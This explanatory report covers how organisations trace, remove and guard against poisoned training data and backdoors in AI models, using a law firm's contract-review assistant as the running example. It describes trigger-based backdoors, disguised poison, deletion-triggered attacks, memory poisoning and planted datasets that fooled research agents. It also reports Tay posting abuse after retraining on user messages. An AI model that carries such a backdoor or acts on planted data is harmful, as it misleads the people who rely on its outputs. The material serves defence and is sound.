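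The backdoor test may have been easy for RepT because every poisoned example began with the same trigger and no clean example contained it. The same team's 2026 study used a harder backdoor, which worked only when the trigger appeared in a certain context. Other training examples contained the trigger in a different context and had correct answers. A law firm could face the same problem if a trigger phrase also appeared in legitimate clauses. A simple method that looked for similar internal activity picked these harmless examples about twice as often as random selection did.

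TracIn did much better in that study, but only with a suitable measure of the behaviour. When Li and colleagues used the model's score for the wrong answer, 95% of the 5% of examples ranked highest were poisoned, compared with 57% when they used the average loss over the whole response, which included an explanation. They then removed the top-ranked 10% of the data and retrained, which lowered the attack success rate from 80.9% to about 5% with little change in ordinary accuracy. A firm whose assistant also writes explanations should therefore measure the verdict separately from the explanation.

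Tracing a fault to its training data is harder when the training examples look nothing like the fault. Reddy and colleagues studied two models that had learned from insecure code and then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They compared the gradients of those answers with the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure programs. This comparison ranked an insecure program above a secure one 86.5% of the time for one model but only 60.4% for the other, where chance is 50%.

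A high rank is only an estimate of an example's influence on the model. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded weakly to the real effect of removing or reweighting the data. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) found that a more detailed method that follows the whole course of training predicted the effect of retraining only over short stretches. The method's rankings of individual examples did not carry over from one training run to another, although the patterns for families of examples did.

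The law firm can read the top-ranked clauses first and count them by labeller. Labeller 23 supplied 800 of the 24,000 clauses, so if the ranking is no better than random, about 8 of the top 250 should be that labeller's. If 150 are, the firm has a good reason to read all 800.

### Looking for groups of poisoned examples

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) built the first tool for tracing a poisoned model to its data, described in *Poison Forensics*. They reasoned that poisoned examples work as a group, so a method that evaluates them one at a time will detect little. Influence functions, one such method, had precision and recall below 69% in one of their tests, and on a larger dataset the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics chips.

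One tracing tool starts with a single wrong answer that an attacker caused. It sorts the training examples into two groups according to how they affect the model's final layer. It then adjusts a copy of the model to forget one group and checks whether the wrong answer becomes less likely. If the answer doesn't become less likely, the tool sets that group aside as clean and divides the remaining examples again. In one experiment, the model gave the wrong answer a probability of roughly 91%. Forgetting a clean group raised this to about 98%, and forgetting a poisoned group cut it to about 0.1%.

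Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, the tool found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples, and at least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. It took between two minutes and three and a half hours. Attackers who disguised their poison as ordinary data mostly weakened their own attack. In a face-recognition test, the disguise cut the attack's success rate from 99.5% to 28% but lowered the tool's precision only to 96%.

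Shan and colleagues tested only image and malware classifiers, and their main backdoor experiments poisoned 10% of the data. They set a high standard for precision because a false result could lead someone to accuse an innocent person. The law firm should be equally careful with labeller 23.

These methods need an example of the fault. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) instead try to predict what preference data will teach a model before anyone trains on it. In this kind of data, each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer. They use a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks the model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They group related features and look for those that are more active in the preferred answers.

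In a test on an 8-billion-parameter model, predictions for general features of the answers explained 90% of the variation in the changes that training produced. Predictions for features tied to a particular kind of prompt, such as speculative physics questions, explained 58%. Some of those prompt groups made up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model noticeably. The analysis also showed that a widely used open dataset was teaching the model to comply with unsafe requests, and tests after training confirmed this.

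In a separate experiment, Bhalla and colleagues poisoned 5% of the data to teach traits such as overconfidence, then largely prevented the model from learning them, although they already knew which trait to look for. The law firm could adapt the method to compare clauses marked "standard" with those marked "needs review", but it might not identify a backdoor's trigger phrase as a distinct concept if the phrase is unremarkable.

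### Going back to an earlier model

The quickest repair is to put an earlier model back into use. If all the false labels were in batch 17, the model trained on version 16 is free of them, and the firm loses only what the assistant learned from later batches. The firm can restore that model the same day if it kept a copy.

If the false labels were spread out, the search would identify version 8 as the last sound version. That version contains 50 false labels, and a model trained on it marks an uncapped indemnity "standard" about half the time. The firm should send every indemnity to a lawyer until it knows whether the labels were spread out.

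### Retraining without the suspect data

Retraining without the poisoned examples removes their effect completely, but only if the firm has found them all. Schoepf (2024) points out in *Potion* that any examples the firm misses can plant the trigger again in the new model. Privacy requests don't have this problem because the firm knows exactly what to delete.

Suppose the firm finds 200 of the 250 false labels. If it deletes those clauses, 50 false labels remain against 50 correct ones, and the probability of "standard" is still 50%. If it corrects the labels instead, 50 false ones remain against 250 correct ones:

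50 / (50 + 250) ≈ 17%

Correcting the labels also helps against a trigger phrase. The training data would then include 200 correctly labeled clauses that contain the phrase and contradict the 50 that are still mislabeled. Deleting the 200 clauses instead would leave nothing in the data to contradict those 50.

Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* describes a test of both kinds of repair on OLMo 2, a family of open models. A harmful behaviour had appeared during preference training without any deliberate poisoning. The researchers ranked the training examples, then either removed the top 30,000 or swapped their preferred and rejected answers, and repeated the preference training. They didn't have to repeat the earlier training because the developers had published a checkpoint from just before that stage.

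Removing data can also do harm. Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023) describe an attack that adds two sets of examples whose effects largely cancel out. The attacker later asks the firm to delete one set, perhaps on privacy grounds, and the other set takes effect. The firm should therefore test a repaired model as thoroughly as a new one, even when it has only deleted data.

### Retraining only part of the system

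According to *Delta-Influence* (2024), unlearning should ideally produce a model equivalent to one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to achieve this with less retraining in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). Like the voting systems described earlier, their method trains a separate model on each part of the data, called a shard. If a shard contains bad data, only its model needs retraining.

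With ten shards of 2,400 clauses, the firm would repeat a tenth of the training if all the false labels were in one shard. It can save more by training each model in stages and storing a checkpoint after each stage. If a shard has eight stages and the first false label is in the sixth, the firm restarts from the fifth checkpoint and repeats only the last three stages.

Sharding saves no retraining if the false labels are spread across all the shards. If the clauses were assigned at random, each of the ten shards would get about 25 false labels, and the firm would have to retrain all ten models. Assigning each labeller's clauses to a single shard would keep labeller 23's work together, but the firm would have to do this before the first training run. Sharding also reduces accuracy and increases computing as much as voting does.

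### Further fine-tuning and approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning adjusts a finished model and is meant to remove the effect of certain examples. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight such methods on an image classifier and on a copy of GPT-2 (a small language model) fine-tuned on film reviews. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned examples, which a firm would rarely have, and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training.

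None of the methods consistently matched retraining. The table shows the results for an attack meant to lower the image classifier's general accuracy, with 2.5% of the training data poisoned. Random guessing would score 10%.

| Repair | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Reversing the training on the poisoned examples | 10.0% |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 43.3% |
| Further training of the last layers on clean data | 63.8% |
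| SCRUB, which trains the model against a copy of itself | 84.2% |
| Further training of the whole model on clean data | 86.7% |
| Full retraining without the poison | 89.2% |

Further training on clean data typically failed to repair models poisoned by attacks aimed at particular inputs, even when general accuracy stayed high. A law firm that judged the repair by overall accuracy would therefore wrongly conclude that it had worked.

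Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. Poisoned examples move the weights further than the same number of ordinary examples, so a small amount of computation isn't enough to move them back. They also move the weights in a direction that clean examples hardly affect, so training on clean data doesn't reverse the change. The researchers found support for both reasons in simple models, and the second fits the earlier calculation, in which unrelated clean clauses did not dilute a trigger phrase.

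If the firm knows the trigger phrase, it can write new clauses that contain it, label them correctly and fine-tune the assistant on them. This is more promising than fine-tuning on unrelated clauses, but it doesn't address a second trigger that nobody has noticed.

Later work has not overturned the main result. *Position* (2026), a paper on the meaning of "unlearning", cites that result as evidence that existing unlearning methods often fail, and argues that poisoning is a good test because it measures behaviour. A model can stop repeating a deleted text but still act on what it learned from it. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) adds that these methods quickly get worse when the defender has identified less than 80% of the bad data.

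Some newer methods have better reported results. Schoepf designed one for cases where the defender has found only some of the poison. It lost 1.41% accuracy on average, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method. *DUP* (2025) detects suspicious examples in a language model's training data, then trains a small adapter to remove the backdoor. It reports better results than competing defences across several models and attacks. These are real improvements, but beating other defences is a lower standard than matching a model trained without the poison.

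For a law firm with a dataset of 24,000 clauses, full retraining is probably a better choice than approximate unlearning, because the firm would have to test an unlearned model at least as carefully as a retrained one. Approximate unlearning would be more useful to the developer of a base model, for whom retraining could take months.

### When the fault is in the base model

The firm can test whether the base model is responsible by fine-tuning a different one on the same 24,000 clauses. If the new assistant makes the same mistake, the clauses are the likely cause. If it doesn't, the problem may lie in the original base model, or the new model may learn less readily from a few examples. Fine-tuning the original base model on a small set of clauses that lawyers have checked would help distinguish these explanations.

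The firm can't retrain a base model or search its training data, so the practical remedy is to replace the model. An earlier release is the easiest substitute, but it may have been trained on the same poisoned web pages. A model from another developer is safer, though it might also have been trained on those pages or on the first model's output. Further fine-tuning is unreliable, because the backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* survived three later stages of training.

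While the firm looks for a replacement, it can use a simple program to send every clause containing words such as "indemnify" to a lawyer, however the assistant classifies it. The firm should also send the developer the clauses the assistant got wrong and the exact version of the model, because the developer has the training data and can look for the cause, and other customers may have the same problem.

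### Finding past work that needs review

Which past work needs review depends on when the false labels arrived. Suppose the firm released a new model after every ten batches. If all the false labels were in batch 17, the first release was unaffected, and only work done with the other three releases needs review. If the labels were spread evenly, the first release was trained on about 62 of them and would have given "standard" a probability of about 56%, so the firm has to review work done with all four.

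Suppose the affected models assessed 90,000 clauses. At two minutes each, a lawyer would need 3,000 hours to read them all. The firm can instead rerun the clauses through the repaired assistant, as with the altered guidance note, and list those whose verdict changes. If there are 1,500, reading them takes 50 hours. Contracts that clients have not yet signed should come first, because the firm can still change them.

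If the repair missed some of the poison, the new model may repeat the old mistakes, and those clauses won't appear on the list. The firm should therefore also search for indemnities by keyword and read a random sample of those whose verdict did not change. If there are 2,000 such clauses and a lawyer finds no mistakes in a sample of 300, the firm can be about 95% confident that no more than 1%, or 20 clauses, are wrong.

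If any faulty verdicts have become training examples, the log should record which model produced each one, so that the firm can remove or correct them before the next training run. The firm should do the same for faulty verdicts copied into guidance notes.

Without a log, the firm would have to treat every contract since the first release as suspect. A log that gives only dates is enough if the firm used one model at a time, but not if different offices used different versions. The firm may have deleted some contracts at clients' request. It can't run the repaired assistant on those, but it can still identify which clients to warn if the log has the client's name and the model's version.

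## What the defences cost and how far organisations use them

Whether a law firm should pay for these defences depends partly on how often poisoning happens. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, point out that an organisation will adopt a defence only if it costs less than the damage it expects from the attack. For defences that work only part of the time, the rule becomes:

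cost of the defence < chance of an attack × loss if it succeeds × share of the loss that the defence prevents

The firm can use its contracts to estimate the loss from an attack and its payroll to estimate the cost of the defences. The chance of an attack is much harder to estimate, because few cases are public and the figures in the available surveys differ by a factor of nearly 20.

### Real cases, attempts and demonstrations

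MITRE, a US research organisation, keeps ATLAS, a public database of attacks on AI systems. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) counts 26 documented scenarios in it from 2016 to 2024, across all kinds of attack on machine learning. So few cases could mean that poisoning is rare, or that victims seldom notice or report it.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released in 2016, is one of the few well-known cases of user data damaging a working system, and one of the oldest. Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports that users sent Tay abusive messages, the bot retrained on them, and within 24 hours it was posting abuse itself. That damage was obvious, whereas someone attacking the law firm would want the error to go unnoticed.

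*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, includes a case closer to the law firm's. One participant wrote that a partner company's labelling staff felt threatened by automation and "either stall or sabotage the labeling effort, harming the models". The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check this account.

In several recent cases, false content online changed what chatbots said, but probably through retrieval rather than training. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page about an invented hot-dog-eating championship for technology reporters. Leading chatbots repeated the claims less than 24 hours later. That is too soon for developers to have trained and released new models, so the chatbots must have found the page by searching the web. AdNews' *Poison groups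 are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers and reports that coordinated misinformation led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, is a larger and more organised attempt. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* cites research that found popular chatbots linking to the network's sites. The links show that the chatbots retrieved its pages, but not whether the pages also changed any model's weights.

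Poison Fountain, a campaign launched in January 2026, aims to get AI companies' web crawlers to collect corrupted text so that models trained on it malfunction. Futurism reported, citing a source who spoke to The Register, that the campaign's members work for major US AI companies. The report appeared about a week after the launch, when nobody knew how much of the text developers had collected or whether it would affect a model.

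Filters would probably remove most of the campaign's text. In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, about 4% of planted comments survived both text extraction and filtering, although filters may treat whole pages differently. Random corruption also poisons a model inefficiently, because the examples don't all train it to do the same thing. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* suggests that AI systems in hospitals and banks may be more exposed than the large chatbots, because they often use narrower datasets with fewer checks. That is plausible, but the article doesn't measure the difference.

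The reported security failures at the data vendors Scale AI and Mercor involved exposed or stolen data, not altered training examples.

*Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tested an attack that planted false datasets where AI research agents might find them. The attack worked to some extent on all three systems tested, with every prompt and for both of the attacker's goals. Agents sometimes rejected the data because it wasn't peer-reviewed or didn't suit the research question. But much of their apparent resistance came from never finding the data, because their searches returned too many results or used overly narrow keywords. An agent with a better search tool might therefore be easier to fool.

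Attackers could also plant false information in an assistant's long-term memory, which carries over from one conversation to the next. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* quotes a security specialist as saying that most examples so far are demonstrations by researchers and that attackers don't yet use the technique widely.

The law firm can conclude that people do try to manipulate AI systems through published text, and that some succeed when a system searches the web. There is very little public evidence of a successful backdoor in a professional system's training data, but this is only weak reassurance because backdoors are hard to detect.

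### Why surveys disagree about how common poisoning is

IO (2025), which sells a platform for managing security and privacy compliance, announced that one in four organisations had fallen victim to data poisoning. The figure comes from a survey by the polling company Censuswide of 3,001 cybersecurity and information security managers in the United States and the United Kingdom, 26% of whom said their organisation had been a victim (Security Boulevard, *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI*, 2025).

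In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, the figure was 1.4%, or two people out of 139. The researchers first asked whether anyone had ever circumvented the participant's AI system, and 24 people (17.3%) said yes. They then asked these people to describe what had happened:

| What the participant described | People |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Misleading a finished model with unusual inputs | 3 |
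| Data breach | 6 |
| Another attack not specific to machine learning | 4 |
| Unclear, or no description | 9 |

Only two of the 24 reported incidents turned out to be poisoning. Another participant mentioned "something kind of like a poisoning attack", then explained that a badly configured filter had let one family of malware dominate the training data. A manager answering a yes-or-no question might well count that as poisoning.

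The two surveys also took place three years apart and had different respondents. Attacks may have become more common, and security managers may hear about incidents that developers don't. With a sample of 139, the true share in 2022 could have been anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%. Even so, it is hard to believe that a quarter of organisations have identified a real poisoning attack, because attacks are difficult to detect and few cases are public. IO also has a commercial interest in a high figure.

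Recent studies by researchers with no product to sell are much smaller. Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals, recruited through a 2023 conference and a university's alumni network. Those with education or work experience in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, but a background in machine learning made no significant difference. The study ran six statistical tests on 12 people, so some of these results could easily be due to chance.

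Surveys of organisations' concerns are no easier to compare. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* describes a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, in which 52% named data exposure as their top concern, 12% named model integrity and 10% named data poisoning. Darktrace, a security company, surveyed more than 1,500 professionals and found in 2026 that 34% were concerned about risks to model integrity, including poisoning, and 23% about the AI supply chain. Darktrace's percentages across all concerns add up to far more than 100, so respondents could evidently choose several, which alone might explain most of the difference between the two surveys. In both, more respondents were concerned about leaked data than about altered data.

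### How well organisations protect their data

Many organisations depend on data and models they didn't create. In their 2023 survey of 271 practitioners, Grosse and colleagues found that 48.1% fine-tuned a third-party model, while only 24.3% said they used no third-party models. About a third of the participants worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees, which can probably spare few people to check what they download.

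Most participants restricted access to their training data. For 71.6%, nobody outside the organisation could access it, and only 6.6% said it was public. But at least 42% of those with restricted data had taken some of it from public sources, and for one in ten, public sources supplied more than three-quarters of it. Outsiders could have altered this public data before the organisations collected it and restricted access.

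The same survey suggests that researchers often study larger attacks than most attackers could manage. Of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier review, 13 assumed that the attacker could change 10% to 30% of the training data. Few of the practitioners got a share in that range from public sources. Many used no public data, and others relied on it heavily. Later results show that a few hundred poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, which makes this less reassuring.

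Newer surveys measure general data management more often than version control. Techzine reports that in a 2026 survey by Thales, a security company, only 34% of organisations knew where all their data was and 39% could fully classify it. An organisation can't hash or restore data it doesn't know it has. ISACA, a professional association that sells training and certificates, surveyed 681 European professionals in February 2026 and found that 26% of organisations followed no AI governance framework. Organisations without a framework seem less likely to check their training data, though following one doesn't guarantee that anyone does.

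In IO's survey, 54% of organisations admitted that they had adopted AI too quickly, and 37% said that employees used AI tools without permission. When an associate pastes a contract into a private chatbot account, for example, the firm has no record of it.

All these newer surveys come from companies or associations that sell security products, compliance services or training. None of the figures above measures how many businesses pin their datasets, verify signatures or use a tool such as DVC. In public projects, few people run hash checks, some licence entries are missing, and strangers can claim some model names, which suggests that these habits are far from universal. Companies may be more or less careful in their private projects.

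In the 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues found that organisations had more safeguards if they had already experienced an attack, thought one was likely or had used AI for longer. The number of employees made no significant difference. Participants who considered poisoning irrelevant mostly said that outsiders couldn't reach their data, which doesn't rule out insiders or poisoned purchases. Some doubted that anyone would bother to attack them.

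Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). Ten named poisoning as the attack that would affect them most, but only six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to deal with attacks on machine learning.

### What the controls would cost the law firm

Storing 100 complete copies of the dataset would cost the law firm about 10 cents a month. If each clause and its label take up 2 kilobytes, all 24,000 fit into 48 megabytes, and 100 copies come to 4.8 gigabytes. Cloud companies charge roughly 2 cents per gigabyte per month.

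For a hospital with a million scans of 10 megabytes each, it matters how the system stores old versions. The scans take up 10 terabytes. If the hospital keeps 100 snapshots and 1% of the files change between one snapshot and the next, the costs are:

| Method | Storage | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| A full copy for every snapshot | 1,000 terabytes | $20,000 |
| Each unchanged file stored once (deduplication) | 19.9 terabytes | $398 |

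Deduplication works this well only if each scan is a separate file. If the hospital packs all the scans into one archive, many tools will store the entire archive again after any change. The NSA also advises organisations to store every permanently edited version of an item, such as a cropped or flipped image, as a new entry. Three edited versions of each scan would increase the original 10 terabytes to 40. The hospital could save space by storing the editing program and its settings, then recreating the edited images when it needs them.

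Hashing takes little time. A processor that hashes 500 megabytes a second would finish the law firm's file in a tenth of a second and the hospital's scans in about five and a half hours.

Most of the law firm's spending would be on people. These are rough assumptions for one year:

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Setting up snapshots, hash checks and backups | 40 |
| Having a second person review 200 label changes a month, at two minutes each | 80 |
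| Reading 285 randomly chosen clauses from each of four deliveries | 38 |
| Practising a full restore and retraining | 16 |
| Total | 174 |

At $150 an hour, this comes to $26,100. If the controls prevented half of the loss from an attack and the yearly chance of an attack were 1.4%, the controls would pay for themselves only if a successful attack cost the firm more than about $3.7 million. If the chance were 26%, a loss of about $200,000 would be enough. Both percentages come from surveys and are not really yearly probabilities, but they show how much the decision depends on the yearly chance of an attack, which nobody has measured well.

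The calculation leaves out the benefit of finding ordinary mistakes. Reading a sample of the clauses and reviewing label changes would also catch careless labelling, which is far more common than poisoning. A firm that would want these checks anyway for quality has to justify only the cost of hashes, backups and restore tests.

Automated filters also create work. The language-model reviewer that Draganov and colleagues tested flagged 7.8% of clean examples. If it flagged the firm's clean clauses at the same rate, a lawyer would need 62 hours to read about 1,850 false alarms.

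Retraining is cheap if the firm is only fine-tuning. A common estimate of the number of calculations in training is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. If the firm's base model has 8 billion weights, each clause has 300 tokens and training goes through the data three times, the estimate is:

6 × 8 billion × (24,000 × 300 × 3) ≈ 1.04 × 10¹⁸ calculations

A modern graphics chip that performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second would finish a run in about 43 minutes. At $3 an hour, each run would cost about $2, and the 18 runs of the more reliable search for a faulty batch would cost about $40. Testing the new model would cost much more, because lawyers have to judge its answers. By the same formula, retraining an 8-billion-weight base model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would take about 500,000 chip-hours and cost $1.5 million.

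Replacing discarded data can be the largest expense. Setting aside labeller 23's 800 clauses removes 3% of the training file, but refusing the vendor's whole delivery removes 83%. At two minutes per clause, the firm's lawyers would need 667 hours to label 20,000 replacements, or $100,000 of their time. Strict rules can also waste web data. In the old image collection, a hash check would have discarded 62% of the images still online.

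### Three organisations with different levels of control

Suppose three law firms want the same contract-review assistant. The first subscribes to a hosted assistant and uploads its guidance notes. The second sends its labelled clauses to an AI company, which fine-tunes a model and runs it for the firm. The third downloads an open model and trains it on computers it controls.

| Control | Hosted assistant | Fine-tuning through a provider | Training an open model |
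|---|---|---|---|
| Pin and hash the base model | At most, choose a named version | At most, choose a named version | Yes |
| Version and hash the training data | No access to it | Yes, up to the upload | Yes |
| Version the reference documents | Yes, if the firm keeps the originals | Yes | Yes |
| Log the documents and model behind each answer | Only as far as the provider reports them | Only as far as the provider reports them | Yes |
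| Find the training examples behind a fault | No | By retraining on parts of its own data | By retraining or by comparing gradients |
| Return to an earlier model | Only while the provider offers it | Only while the provider offers it | Yes, if the firm kept a copy |

The first firm has the least control and the least to maintain. It can keep versioned originals of its guidance notes, compare them with the uploaded copies and run a fixed set of test clauses every month. If the answers change while the notes stay the same, the firm knows something at the provider has changed. It depends on the provider for everything else. One respondent in Kumar and colleagues' study said their organisation used machine learning as a service and expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. That expectation is reasonable for the base model, but the provider can't know that someone at the firm has altered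 a guidance note.

The second firm can apply most of the defences to its own training data. It can have people read samples of the clauses, record a root hash before each upload and keep the exact file it sent. It can also search for a faulty batch by paying for several training runs. But it can't check that the provider trained on the file unchanged or use attribution methods that need the model's weights. If the provider withdraws the base model, the firm can't repeat an old run.

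The third firm can use every control in the table if its staff understand them. It still can't inspect most of the text that the open model's developer trained on. It also takes on risks that a provider would otherwise manage, such as downloading a model from an account whose owner has changed. The second arrangement may be safer for a firm with no engineers, because the firm would have nobody to run hash checks, while a provider with a competent security team could manage these risks for it.

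### The guidance from four countries' agencies

The NSA, two other US agencies and the national cybersecurity agencies of the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand published the most detailed official advice on protecting AI data in May 2025. Besides signed revisions and an append-only ledger, the agencies suggest that buyers consider requiring dataset and model suppliers to certify formally that their products are free from known compromised data.

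A certificate covers only known problems, so the contract vendor could honestly sign one while labeller 23's 250 false labels were undiscovered in the file. A certificate still gives the vendor a reason to look for problems, and it may help the firm recover money if the vendor knew about the labels and said nothing.

The agencies say it is currently impractical to prescribe exact methods for filtering malicious text out of web-scale data, and they call filtering "a best-effort endeavor". They want developers of base models to describe their filters and provide test results showing how well the filters work. They also advise organisations that lack the resources for proper checks not to use web-crawled datasets until better ways of establishing trust exist. A small law firm can follow that advice for its own training data, but it can hardly do so when choosing a base model, because nearly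 all capable language models were trained on web data.

For web data without a trusted original, the agencies suggest relying on agreement between sources. A developer might accept an image and its caption only if the same pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many sites to poison the data. But this rule would also discard true information that appears in only one place, such as a specialist's page on a rare disease.

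The guidance recommends adding clean data so that the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples. The backdoor experiments that Souly and colleagues published later that year give reason to doubt that this works unless the clean examples contradict the poisoned ones.

The guidance has no legal force. It is mainly for organisations such as US government agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, and a ten-person firm would struggle to follow all of it. Saving the original files, restricting who can change them and checking their hashes before training is a sensible start, because these steps cost little and make later investigations possible.

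### Legal duties and supplier contracts

The EU's AI Act makes some of these practices compulsory, but only for uses it classes as high-risk. Article 10 covers training, validation and test data. Developers must manage how they collect, label and clean it, record where it came from, and make it as complete and free of errors as possible. Article 15, on accuracy and security, names data poisoning and requires developers to take appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data or pre-trained components.

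Under the original timetable, both articles applied from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A bank buying data now for a model it will use in 2028 should still ask for the records immediately, because the vendor may not be able to reconstruct them later.

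The Act's high-risk list includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but not reviewing commercial contracts for a private client, so Articles 10 and 15 would not normally apply to the law firm's assistant. Penningtons Manches Cooper warns that the Act can apply to a UK business with no office in the EU if clients there use its system's output. Penningtons cites fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches. The limit for breaking Articles 10 and 15 is €15 million or 3%.

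The rules for medical devices cover deliberate attacks in less detail. According to *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, the US Food and Drug Administration requires plans for future changes to an AI device and continuous monitoring of its performance, but these requirements mainly address gradual decline. According to the paper, neither the EU's device rules nor the AI Act requires a specific test for resistance to attack. Article 15 of the AI Act mentions poisoning but leaves the manufacturer to decide which measures are appropriate. A manufacturer could therefore pass the required performance tests without testing for a backdoor.

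The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and to cover matters such as data security in those contracts. Banks also need the right to inspect suppliers of important services. These rules should help a bank that uses a hosted assistant, but a one-off dataset purchase may not count as a technology service under the Act.

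A contract can cover matters that the law does not. Penningtons Manches Cooper recommends that customers negotiate rules on data handling, warranties of data integrity, audit rights, deadlines for reporting incidents, performance standards and a clear division of liability. The customer should investigate the supplier before signing, including how the supplier manages its own subcontractors. For the contract vendor, those subcontractors might include the people who label the clauses.

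A warranty has to define what counts as bad data. A vendor cannot promise that all 20,000 labels are correct, so it might promise an error rate of no more than 5%. The attacker's 250 false labels are only 1.25% of the delivery, so the vendor could keep that promise without removing any of them. The firm should therefore also set a limit for each important type of clause. A lawyer who checked the uncapped indemnities against a 5% limit of their own would then find the problem.

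The contract could also require the vendor to supply a root hash and labeller numbers, and to report any break-in within a few days. These terms cost the vendor little if it already keeps such records. Compensation is less dependable, because the vendor may cap its liability at the price of the data, and a small customer of a large AI company will probably have to accept standard terms.

### Privacy rules and detection in health care

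Privacy rules can make it harder for a hospital to look for poisoning. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) describe a scenario in which a group of fake patients gives misleading medical histories at several clinics, and these enter the hospital's records and later become training data. Each visit looks normal, so staff would have to compare many patients' records to find the pattern.

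The US health privacy law HIPAA and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) both limit that kind of comparison. They allow it for some purposes, including health care operations and legitimate security interests, but a hospital first has to establish a formal procedure, document its reasons and make sure it doesn't discriminate against groups of patients. Abtahi and colleagues say most institutions avoid large searches across identifiable records for fear of breaking the rules, but describe these difficulties as practical hurdles rather than absolute legal barriers.

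The researchers estimate that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to detect poisoning, and sometimes years. These estimates are their judgement, informed by 41 security studies, and all eight of their scenarios are hypothetical. They rate their confidence as medium for five scenarios and low for three. One passage of the paper lists the delays among its empirical findings, although they were not measured, which could mislead a reader who skipped the methods.

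When hospitals use federated learning, each one trains the model on its own patients' records and shares only the changes to the model's weights. This keeps the records private, but the other hospitals can't inspect the data behind a suspicious change. The EU plans to connect health data from its 27 member states through the European Health Data Space, and the Commission has until March 2027 to adopt the detailed rules. Abtahi and colleagues want those rules to include protection against poisoned contributions.

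They also suggest running several different models on the same cases and investigating when one starts to disagree with the others about a particular group of patients. Nobody would need to search through training records. But nobody has tested the idea in hospitals, and the researchers haven't assessed its cost or how many false alarms it would produce. As with voting systems, a backdoor in a shared base model could affect every model at once.

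### Deleting data from a permanent history

Version control keeps old data, while privacy law sometimes requires an organisation to delete it. Under the GDPR, people can in many cases ask for their personal data to be erased, and a client's contract may give it a similar right. The NSA allows for such deletions in its advice on append-only records, but doesn't explain how to make them without breaking the history.

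Suppose a client asks the law firm to delete 60 of its clauses. The firm would have to remove them from every earlier snapshot as well as the newest version, but rewriting the whole history would make an honest deletion look the same as tampering.

A better method is to hash each clause separately before hashing the batch, and to add a random number, called a salt, to each clause:

batch hash = h(h(salt₁, clause₁), …, h(salt₅₀₀, clause₅₀₀))

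The firm then deletes the text and salt of the client's clauses but keeps their hashes. It can still calculate the batch hash and show that the other clauses haven't changed. Contracts contain a lot of standard wording, so without the salt, someone could hash likely clauses and see which ones matched. The firm should still take legal advice on whether a remaining hash counts as personal data.

Organisations can also encrypt each client's clauses with a separate key. Deleting the key makes the clauses unreadable in every snapshot and backup at once, as long as nobody has kept a copy of the key or the unencrypted text. The NSA recommends a similar technique, cryptographic erasure, for wiping drives before reuse. Encryption can make deduplication less effective, because identical clauses no longer match when they are encrypted with different keys. It also gives a dishonest employee a quick way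 to destroy evidence, so two people should have to approve deleting a key.

Neither method removes what a model has already learned from the clauses. The law firm can retrain its assistant for a few dollars, but a customer of a hosted service has to ask the provider what it did with the data and whether it can remove the data's effect on the model.

Deletion can also make poisoning worse. Suppose the client's 60 clauses include 20 of the 50 correctly labelled uncapped indemnities. Retraining without them leaves 250 false labels and only 30 correct ones, which by the earlier formula raises the probability of "standard" from 83% to 89%. The firm should therefore check which types of clause it is about to lose and replace them where it can.

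If the firm already suspects an attack, it may be able to keep some of the data longer, because the GDPR allows exceptions for legal claims and legal obligations. Otherwise it can keep a record of each deleted clause's type, label and labeller number, provided these details don't identify the client. An investigator could no longer repeat the original training run exactly, but could still count how many uncapped indemnities each labeller had marked "standard".
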